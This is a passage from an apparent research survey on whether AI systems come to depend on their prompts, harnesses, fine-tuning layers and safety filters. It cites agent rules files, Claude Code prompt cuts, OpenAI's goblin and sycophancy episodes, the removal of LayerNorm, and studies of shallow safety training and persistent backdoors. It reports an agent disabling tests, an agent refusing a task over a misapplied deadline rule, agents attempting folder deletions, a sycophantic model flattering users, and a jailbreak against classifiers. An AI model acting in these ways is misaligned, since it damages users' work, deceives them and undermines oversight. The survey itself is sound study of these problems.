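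In terms of the biological theory, the changes are strongly biased and there is little selection against that bias. But new features normally require new decision points, so changes written by people might be biased too, and these figures include none for comparison. The figures also measure complexity rather than dependence.

Under Lehman's law, whether software grows more complex depends on how much work people put into simplifying it, and AI tools may affect that work as well. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compared open-source projects before and after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. Occasional contributors wrote more code, and proposed changes needed 2.4% more revision. The core contributors, who know a project best, made 19% fewer changes of their own and did 6.5% more reviewing of other people's.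 Unless AI tools also remove unnecessary code, the people best placed to remove it will have less time to do so.

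## Can prompts and agent scaffolding be stripped out again?

A developer can delete any part of a prompt or harness in minutes, so any ratchet in AI systems should be weakest here. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, because programmers often keep an agent's instructions in the same public repositories as their code.

### Every mistake becomes a rule

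A coding agent usually starts each session by reading a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes the project and lists rules. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) advises programmers to respond to every mistake with a permanent change. Suppose an agent disables a test and the programmer accepts this by accident. The programmer then adds three safeguards: a rule in the file against disabling tests, an automatic check that searches for disabled tests, and a second agent that reviews the code and rejects them. Osmani would remove a rule only when a more capable model has made it redundant.

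Many programmers work this way. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active projects and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. The median project with such files had 818 words of instructions.

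Programmers add instructions to these files much more often than they delete them. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 changes to existing files. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded them and 19 deleted some.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once. Among 52 files tracked through their first rewrite, the median file shrank by 73.1% and then grew by 4.8% per change, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

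A rules file may grow more slowly once it covers the common mistakes. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), the number of behaviour rules rose from 5 to 16 in two weeks, reached 18 in the third week and stayed there in the fourth. This evidence comes from one team over 11 sessions.

Chakrabarti calls the cycle of growth, rewriting and regrowth a ratchet. The cycle shows that the number of instructions in an agent's file grows, but the agent may need far fewer than the file contains.

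### Why old instructions stay

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they wrote an instruction. Programmers who don't remember the reason can't check whether it still applies, so they have to experiment. Removing one instruction at a time can mislead them if two instructions cover the same requirement. To be certain, they would have to test every combination, and the median file in the study had 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion combinations.

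If forgetting is the cause, an instruction should become less likely to be deleted as it ages. Chakrabarti found that the chance of deletion halved about every three changes to the file. At that rate, 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted unless someone rewrote the whole file. Programmers were also 1.33 times as likely to delete their own instructions as other people's. The data were a worse fit for a model in which the chance of deletion fell only because bad instructions were deleted early and good ones survived.

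Programmers usually don't write down why they added an instruction. Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions had no stated reason, and that only 10.8% of projects with instruction files cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in those files. As with safety clutter, many instructions therefore stay because nobody knows whether they are needed.

Chakrabarti tested whether recording the reasons for a prompt's instructions would help. One AI model carried out writing tasks with hidden but checkable requirements, such as using a certain word exactly five times. Another model tried to work out a suitable prompt over many rounds, seeing only vague reports of what had gone wrong. In some runs, the prompt-writing model could attach a comment to each instruction explaining why it was there.

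After 51 rounds, prompts written without comments had more than three times as many instructions as the original tasks, while prompts written with comments were only 1.4% longer than the originals. Both kinds met 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% for the original instructions. The extra instructions in the longer prompts evidently contributed nothing overall, and comments recording the reasons were enough to keep them out.

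Chakrabarti also tried this on real instruction files from 11 projects. The programmers' rewrites had cut the files from 111 instructions to 27 on average, and the share of requirements met fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. An AI model that had reconstructed the reasons for the instructions from each project's history cut only 17% of them, and the share rose from 42.1% to 44.2%. So some of the instructions were useless, but the programmers' rewrites also removed useful ones.

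### Do the instructions help?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without the projects' own instruction files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Instruction files in general, including those written by AI models, raised costs by over 20%.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result in 288 runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one. OpenAI's Codex solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Khatri also examined the near misses and found that the agents usually failed because of poor engineering, which no fact about the project would have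 fixed.

These results measure whether the finished code passed its tests, so the files can still be useful in other ways. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally follow the instructions, so a file can still determine which tools an agent uses or how it formats its code. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. A team that cares about its conventions or its time can therefore need an instruction that a team wanting only working code could remove.

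It is less clear whether long files do harm. Chakrabarti cites research in which models follow instructions less reliably when given more of them. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested this over 1,650 sessions and, according to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, found that neither a file's length nor contradictions within it had a significant effect on how well models followed instructions.

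Hassanzadeh Aliabadi asked whether individual fixes were still needed. For six weeks, the author logged every repeatable mistake that AI agents made while working in a personal archive of documents, along with the rule or automatic check added in response. For each of five fixes, the author then restored the archive to its state just before the fix and had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, repeat the original task with and without it.

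The model finished four of the five tasks, and in three of them it avoided the old mistake even without the fix. In the fourth, it forgot to update totals elsewhere in the documents after adding a file. It made this mistake in all three runs without the automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. The model declined the fifth task in all six runs because another rule told it to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The replay used the computer's current date, which made old deadlines look urgent.

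These results are only suggestive, because each condition had just three runs and only one of the three avoided mistakes tested a written rule. But all 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. If checking old rules is that cheap, a team doesn't have to keep them just because it doesn't know whether they're still needed.

### Anthropic takes a harness apart

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a harness that could build a complete application from a request of one to four sentences. Its three AI agents were a planner that expanded the request into a specification, a generator that wrote the program, and an evaluator that clicked through the result like a user and reported bugs. The generator built one feature per sprint, and before each sprint it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished.

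The harness made a large difference at first. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked for a program for making video games, it working alone produced one in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. With the harness, it produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness by removing much of it at once while also trying some new ideas. Performance fell, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had been load-bearing. Removing one part at a time worked better:

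| Part | Why it was there | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold, so the harness started a fresh agent with handover notes | Dropped with Opus 4.5, which had largely lost the habit |
| Sprints | They split the work into pieces the model could manage | Dropped with Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for over two hours without them |
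| Planner | It turned a short request into a full specification | Kept, because without it the generator built programs with fewer features |
| Evaluator | It found bugs that the generator missed or excused | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |

The evaluator's value came to depend on the task. With Opus 4.5, most builds were near the limit of what the model could do alone, and the evaluator found serious problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably, and there the evaluator only added cost. It still helped with harder tasks, such as building a music program, where it found that the record button didn't record anything.

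The evidence is one engineer's informal judgement of a few applications. Opus 4.6 also came out during the work, so the removals coincided with a change of model. Still, the context resets clearly went from being essential with Sonnet 4.5 to being what Anthropic called "dead weight" one model generation later.

This is the opposite of the pattern the two-date test is meant to detect. Removing the resets was harmful at first but harmless later, because the behaviour they compensated for had improved rather than decayed.

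Unneeded parts can still accumulate if nobody checks for them. Developers also add new parts, because a better model makes harder tasks possible. Osmani says harnesses "don't shrink, they move," as when developers remove the code that handled context resets and add a system for remembering several days of work.

Developers can make such changes easier by keeping the parts separate. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that originally ran the harness, the session record and the agent's workspace in a single container (an isolated environment on a server). If the container failed, the session was lost. The company separated the three, so engineers can now replace any one without disturbing the others.

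### Cutting Claude Code's prompt by 80%

The largest reported cut came in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

Some of the removed rules had compensated for poor judgement in older models. The prompt used to include a default rule against writing comments in code, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. That rule was wrong for complicated code and for users who wanted comments. The new prompt replaces it with an instruction to write code that resembles the code around it. Anthropic had also found contradictory instructions from different sources in the same request, such as one to document work as appropriate and another not to write comments.

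This result seems to conflict with Chakrabarti's finding that wholesale rewrites made instruction files less effective. But Chakrabarti tested those files on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Anthropic shortened the prompt only for its more advanced models. A weaker model may well need instructions that a stronger one doesn't.

The 80% figure also overstates how much text disappeared. Anthropic moved its instructions for reviewing and verifying code into skills, which are files the agent opens only when a task needs them. It moved instructions for using tools into the tools' descriptions, some of which load only on request. It deleted other text, such as repeated instructions.

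Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's archive shows that the length of one file can be a misleading measure of total rule text. On day 15 of the study, the author capped the length of the main rule file, which then shrank from 3,543 words to 1,435 by the end. But the total rule text tripled over the whole study, from 4,921 words to 15,122, because rules moved into skills and other files. The total grew again even after a deliberate clear-out cut it by 32%.

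Instructions can also move from the prompt into the model. Mikhail's *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the prompt before and after the release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, and Mikhail suspects that Anthropic had trained the model to do what some of the deleted lines required. If so, those requirements were still part of the system, but in a layer that is harder to edit.

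The main doubt about the July result concerns rare harms. Anthropic had included strong guidance partly to prevent disasters such as deleted files. Coding evaluations mostly measure whether an agent completes its task, so an agent could score just as well while destroying someone's work once in 10,000 sessions.

Agents still attempt risky commands. Across 74 of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's working sessions, a program that checks commands before they run blocked 13 of 19 attempts to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history. Some of the blocked commands may have been harmless. The program is separate from the prompt, so shortening the prompt would not remove it.

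Outsiders can't easily tell whether Claude Code's prompt has grown back since July, because Anthropic doesn't publish it. The software company Piebald extracts the pieces of the prompt from each release. Its count once jumped from 350 to 515, but Piebald attributes the increase to better coverage, so it isn't evidence that the prompt grew. To measure regrowth, someone would have to count all the text that reaches the model in a typical session, including skills and tool descriptions, before the cut and at several dates after it.

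### A line that passed weeks of tests

Three months before the big cut, one line added to Claude Code's prompt had shown how much depends on the choice of tests. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026.

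Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the new line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company deleted the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

Deleting the line was easy, but tracing the complaints to their causes was hard. In March, Anthropic had lowered the model's default amount of reasoning, and a bug had begun erasing the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. This is an example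 of masking in a working AI product, though it was brief and nothing came to depend on it.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also promised to release changes more slowly if they might make the model less capable. The July cut came after these commitments, so it is more credible than a cut tested only on the earlier evaluations.

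### Safety rules follow a different pattern

Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its consumer apps, so outsiders can see which lines it adds and removes. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found several deletions. One was a statement that Donald Trump was the current US president, which the new model already knew from more recent training data. Anthropic later added a similar patch to Opus 5's prompt about events after that model's training ended (quoted in Willison, 2026). A later model should not need this patch.

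Anthropic also removed a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" from Opus 4.7's prompt, presumably because the model no longer overused them. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) lists the same rule among the additions for Fable 5.1. Newer models don't lose every bad habit, and OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins unless they are relevant suggests that models can also acquire new ones. Developers can restore rules like these about as easily as they can delete them.

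Rules about harm have mostly grown. Opus 4.7's prompt had a much longer section on child safety and a new one on eating disorders. Fable 5.1's prompt added long rules on copyright and a paragraph on illegal drugs. Mikhail noticed the same contrast in Claude Code in 2025. Rules about style became looser, while a single rule about Git, which stores a project's history, grew into a list of prohibitions. Mikhail thought the new prohibitions read like responses to real incidents. But Fable 5.1's prompt also dropped rules against encouraging users to prolong a conversation. Some rules that seem to have been deleted may have been moved to an unpublished part of the prompt.

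In the tests of Fable 5.1, the system prompt masked a weakness on illegal drugs. That prompt included a new paragraph telling the model to refuse specific advice on doses, timing and combinations, so Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were not compared under the same prompt. If Anthropic added the paragraph because it had seen the weakness, then the weakness came before the paragraph that masks it, whereas in CNE the masking part comes first.

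In October 2026, OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and reorganised the document around five broad values. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover. The company still sets firm boundaries that the models must act within.

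### When better models make parts unnecessary

Prompts and harnesses accumulate parts, but there is little sign that AI systems become steadily more dependent on them. Developers have often been able to remove old parts after testing them with newer models. The same argument applies less strongly to instruction files, because cutting them wholesale can remove something useful, though a programmer can put it back.

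Better models are less likely to make safety rules unnecessary, because a safety rule usually restrains something the model can do, and greater ability may make that restraint more important. Sprints and context resets, by contrast, made up for something the model could not do, so they were no longer needed when it improved. *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example involving access credentials, the digital keys that let an agent use other services. One precaution is to limit what each key can do, but this requires an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited key. As Claude became more capable, Anthropic chose the stronger precaution of keeping the keys entirely out of reach of the code Claude writes.

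A model could also come to depend on its harness by adapting to it during training. Osmani reports that companies now train models inside their own harnesses, and that changing how a tool works can then make a model perform unexpectedly worse. This adaptation can't be complete, since Opus 4.6 scored far higher on one coding benchmark in another developer's harness than in Claude Code. But if a model has adapted to a tool, developers can delete the tool in minutes and may still have to train the model further before it works well without it.

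## Can the effects of one training layer be taken out of a model?

Developers can delete a prompt or an external filter without changing the rest of the system, but fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that store the model's grammar, knowledge and coding skill. Unless developers kept those adjustments in a separate adapter, they cannot simply switch them off in the finished model.

Developers can still go back to a saved copy of the weights, but they lose any training done after that copy was saved. If they train a model to write clearly, then to be playful, then to use tools, restoring the copy from before the playful stage also removes the tool training. To remove only the playfulness, they have to repeat the tool training on the older copy or train the finished model further, which may change other behavior too.

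### How the goblins spread

In November 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

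The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as without Nerdy.

The prompt explained only some of this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The grader that was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

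OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The company also reused some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, so an answer that scored well partly because it mentioned a goblin could become one of those examples and lead to more goblins.

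OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 once users could no longer select the personality. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It launched without the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for its coding agent, Codex, telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice.

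So removing the source of a habit didn't remove the habit from a model already in training. The habit came before the prompt instruction that masks it, so this is not CNE. OpenAI also repaired the training process instead of relying on the instruction, and it published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction. The goblins were hard to get rid of, but nothing seems to have come to depend on them.

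### The sycophancy rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had been able to reverse an entire update. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the problem.

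An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while other signals score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If one change moves 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to the others, the candid answer still wins by 1.25 points (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 3), so each of three such changes would pass if tested separately. Together, they leave the primary signal with only 55% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.25 points.

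This case is closer to CNE than the goblins are, because the primary signal was already in place when OpenAI added a reward biased towards flattery. A strong enough primary signal could have masked that bias, but the new reward also weakened the primary signal, so the fault showed within days. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

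Automatic evaluations and a small user trial had given good results. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could remove this training layer within days because the old model still existed and little yet depended on the new one. The rollback removed the whole update, including any improvements from fresher data and better use of memory, rather than the sycophancy alone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists further planned remedies, including changes to training and system prompts and additional guardrails.

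### Self-repair inside a network

Researchers also use ablation to find out whether parts of a network depend on each other. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next word. The layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and blocks of simpler units called neurons.

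In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with output from unrelated prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer. Some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

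The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, although the network's weights stay the same throughout. Some researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but the developers had trained this model without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may sometimes break components, which would make backups useful, but they call this a conjecture.

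Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads across several model families and sizes. The effect was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain all of these results.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a single mechanism can, and that "self-repair" is a misleading name for it. In their account, the parts that seem to step in were already pushing against the removed part. Taking it away simply releases the pressure. They describe the contribution E of such a counterweight with a straight line:

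E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from the part under study. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the counterweight contributes at λ = 0, and γ is negative. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the counterweight contributes −1 in the intact model, so it opposes the answer. With the signal gone, it contributes 0.5, so it supports the answer. The counterweight follows the same rule in both cases, though an experimenter who saw only those two results might think it had reacted to the damage.

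Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 directions the signal could reach in the networks, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the range. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that task, but they tested no other task and read the answer from a single word.

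The backup can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten attention heads, one at a time, from a 410-million-parameter model. The backup response grew with each removal, but by the tenth the model had released almost all of its reserve of opposing pressure.

Backups make it hard to tell which parts of a model matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, by ranking attention heads by how much their removal mattered. When the rest of the model was intact, a backup had a 0.60 chance of ranking above a head that was not a backup, not much better than the 0.50 expected from random ranking. Once the researchers had removed the primary heads, the chance rose to 0.94. It is similarly hard to tell whether a filter matters when another filter does the same job.

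These experiments show that networks contain the masking that CNE requires, and that it can exist before any damage. Further training could therefore weaken one component with little effect on the model's answers, until the model needed the backup. But none of the experiments tested this by following a network through further training. Researchers could do so by saving copies of a model during fine-tuning and disabling the backup in each one. If the primary component had weakened while the backup compensated for it, disabling the backup would do more damage in the later copies.

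### Removing layer normalisation

Layer normalisation in GPT-2 is the clearest case of a part that a model depends on but that can still be removed. Before a component of the network reads the running total, layer normalisation rescales the numbers in it by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation, and then applying a fixed adjustment learned in training. Developers introduced it to keep training stable, and nearly every large language model uses it.

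Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the changing standard deviation with a constant, which makes the rescaling a simple fixed operation. Replacing it everywhere at once broke GPT-2 Small. The model's loss, which is lower when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) better, is normally about 3. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly 5%. Guessing evenly among its 50,000 or so tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. After the replacement, the loss either stayed above 20 or became impossible to calculate, and further training did not fix it.

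Replacing the normalisation worked when it was done in one place at a time, with a little fine-tuning after each step. The loss jumped at some steps but then came down again. The best version reached a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that kept its normalisation and had the same amount of fine-tuning. The process took about two hours on one graphics processor.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, repeated this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. The losses below are for the kind of web text used in the fine-tuning:

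| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with normalisation | Loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

GPT-2 can work without normalisation because the rest of the network, which had adjusted to its presence, can also adjust to its absence. An engineer who only deleted the normalisation would wrongly conclude that the model cannot work without it. Removing it with fine-tuning took a few hundred training steps and slightly reduced the model's quality. The reduction seems to be permanent, as Baroni and colleagues found that more fine-tuning did not eliminate it. Heimersheim estimated that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million parameters to 93 million, and would not expect the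 developer of a commercial model to accept it.

A median can also hide rare failures. On a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130. The difference came from a tiny share of samples on which the model was wildly overconfident. A model with a safety layer removed could likewise look normal on most inputs and fail badly on a few.

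Later work has made the removal smoother. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) phases normalisation out gradually and reaches similar losses if it keeps the final normalisation step. Removing that step too raises the loss modestly in some cases. But all these models are small by current standards. Normalisation is also a well-defined operation that researchers can locate exactly, while a learned habit such as refusing dangerous requests has no such obvious boundary.

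### Is safety training a thin layer?

Some studies find that safety training changes little in a model. A language model writes one token at a time and tends to continue as it began, so once it starts to refuse, it usually keeps refusing. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training can therefore work by changing only the opening of an answer, with little pressure to change anything later. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that people usually start their example answers with a refusal, and that developers penalise large changes from the model's earlier behaviour during training.

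Safety behaviour can also persist when a model's other abilities decline. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that disabling the attention heads most important for reasoning made models reason much worse, but their performance on safety tests stayed stable. This suggests that refusing does not require careful thought about harm.

Other studies conclude that safety is closely tied to a model's other abilities. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched the weight changes that training had made in five Llama and Qwen models for directions that affected only safety. The directions that most affected safety also had a large effect on useful abilities. When they trained models on mathematics mixed with harmful examples and then tried to subtract the harmful part of the change, the models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

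In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding the part of a network responsible for safety. They could not reproduce one method but ran the other three on ten sets of harmful questions. They measured overlap as the number of parts found every time, divided by the number found at least once. Most results were between 0.28 and 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Overlap fell when they excluded parts that also mattered for harmless tasks, from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons in one Llama model.

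This measure can be low even when the searches find mostly the same parts. Suppose each of the ten searches finds 100 parts, of which 90 are the same every time and 10 are unique to that search. Together they find 190 different parts, of which 90 are common to all ten, so the overlap is only 0.47. The results therefore count against a sharply bounded safety region, but they don't rule out a substantial common core.

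The two sets of findings are compatible. Safety training can have a shallow effect on a model's answers, and be easy for later training to override, even though the weight changes behind it are hard to separate from the rest of the model. Similarly, it is easy to scribble over a pencil drawing but hard to erase one line without smudging the others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that finding a few components involved in refusal doesn't mean that safety as a whole is an added filter.

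Overriding a behaviour may not remove it either. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models towards a behaviour, then away from it, then towards it again. The second stage quickly reversed the behaviour, whether it was safe or harmful. But models given more training in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster in the third, even when they had scored about the same as the others just before relearning. The earlier training evidently left a trace that ordinary tests of behaviour did not detect. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and were fine-tuned only briefly, so the effect may differ in larger systems.

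Some unwanted training is much harder to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites research in which deliberately planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular cue, persisted through several kinds of safety training. A developer may therefore struggle to remove a hidden fault from a model that easily loses its safeguards.

The depth of safety training also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that trains a model in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, the model's avoidance of unsafe text averaged 9.0 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.3 under the standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal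 signals can continue to register harm throughout a response, even when the text gives no sign of it. A model with shallow safety behaviour may therefore have a deeper ability to recognise harm.

Some researchers are deliberately trying to make safety training harder to remove. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeatedly identifies the neurons that contribute most to refusals and suppresses them during training, so that the model has to spread refusal over many other neurons. *Beyond Safe Data* argues for starting safety training during pretraining. Both approaches could protect a model from tampering, but they would also make it harder to correct a safety rule that turned out to be wrong.

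### Does a new model start afresh?

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, but the new model inherits none of the old model's weights and therefore none of the dependencies between them. However, it may learn from the old model's outputs, and the same graders may score both. For example, GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained references to goblins, even though OpenAI never launched that model with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also wrote in its account of the sycophancy problem that its fine-tuning examples come from existing models as well as from people.

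Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied this kind of inheritance in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They had "teacher" models write out their reasoning about whether requests were safe, then fine-tuned six "student" models on that reasoning. Bigger teachers gave safer answers but did not always produce safer students. Training on a weak teacher's reasoning could also damage a student. One student with 14 billion parameters lost about half of its general ability after being trained on reasoning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

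The students also kept unsafe behaviour from before this training. Their unsafe answers were closer to the original student model, measured by internal activity, than their safe answers were. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose the answer least like the original model from eight attempts. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three safety tests, and it still helped after a further round of reinforcement learning. The resemblance is only a correlation, but the improvement suggests that it does track behaviour kept from the original model. A model can therefore inherit faults from its teacher through data and from its own earlier version through weights.

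Data is easier to clean than weights if developers know what to look for. Suppose that without filtering, each model generation would use a verbal tic 2.75 times as often as the last, which matches the 175% rise in uses of "goblin" after GPT-5.1. If the rate depends only on how many examples of the tic are in the training data, removing 64% of them would stop the growth, because 0.36 × 2.75 is about 1. OpenAI could filter for "goblin" because the word is easy to search for. A keyword search can't find a slight tendency to flatter, or to give dangerous details after a polite refusal, and a grader with the same bias would score it highly.

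A model can also inherit a habit without depending on it. GPT-5.5 didn't need the habit it inherited, and a later model could lose it without harm. The ratchet would continue across generations only if each new model needed something the previous one could do without. A developer could check this by training two small models from scratch, one with the previous generation's outputs and graders and one without them. If the first model needed more prompts and filters to meet the same safety standard, starting again with new weights would not have been enough to stop the ratchet.

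## Do safety filters and monitors weaken what lies beneath them?

A classifier that runs outside a model is easier to replace than a behavior trained into the model's weights. Anthropic has already replaced the classifiers it designed in 2025 with a system that costs far less to run.

### How Anthropic replaced its classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first system, in which one classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. The list allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas.

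The company then tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation required by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all or most of the forbidden questions.

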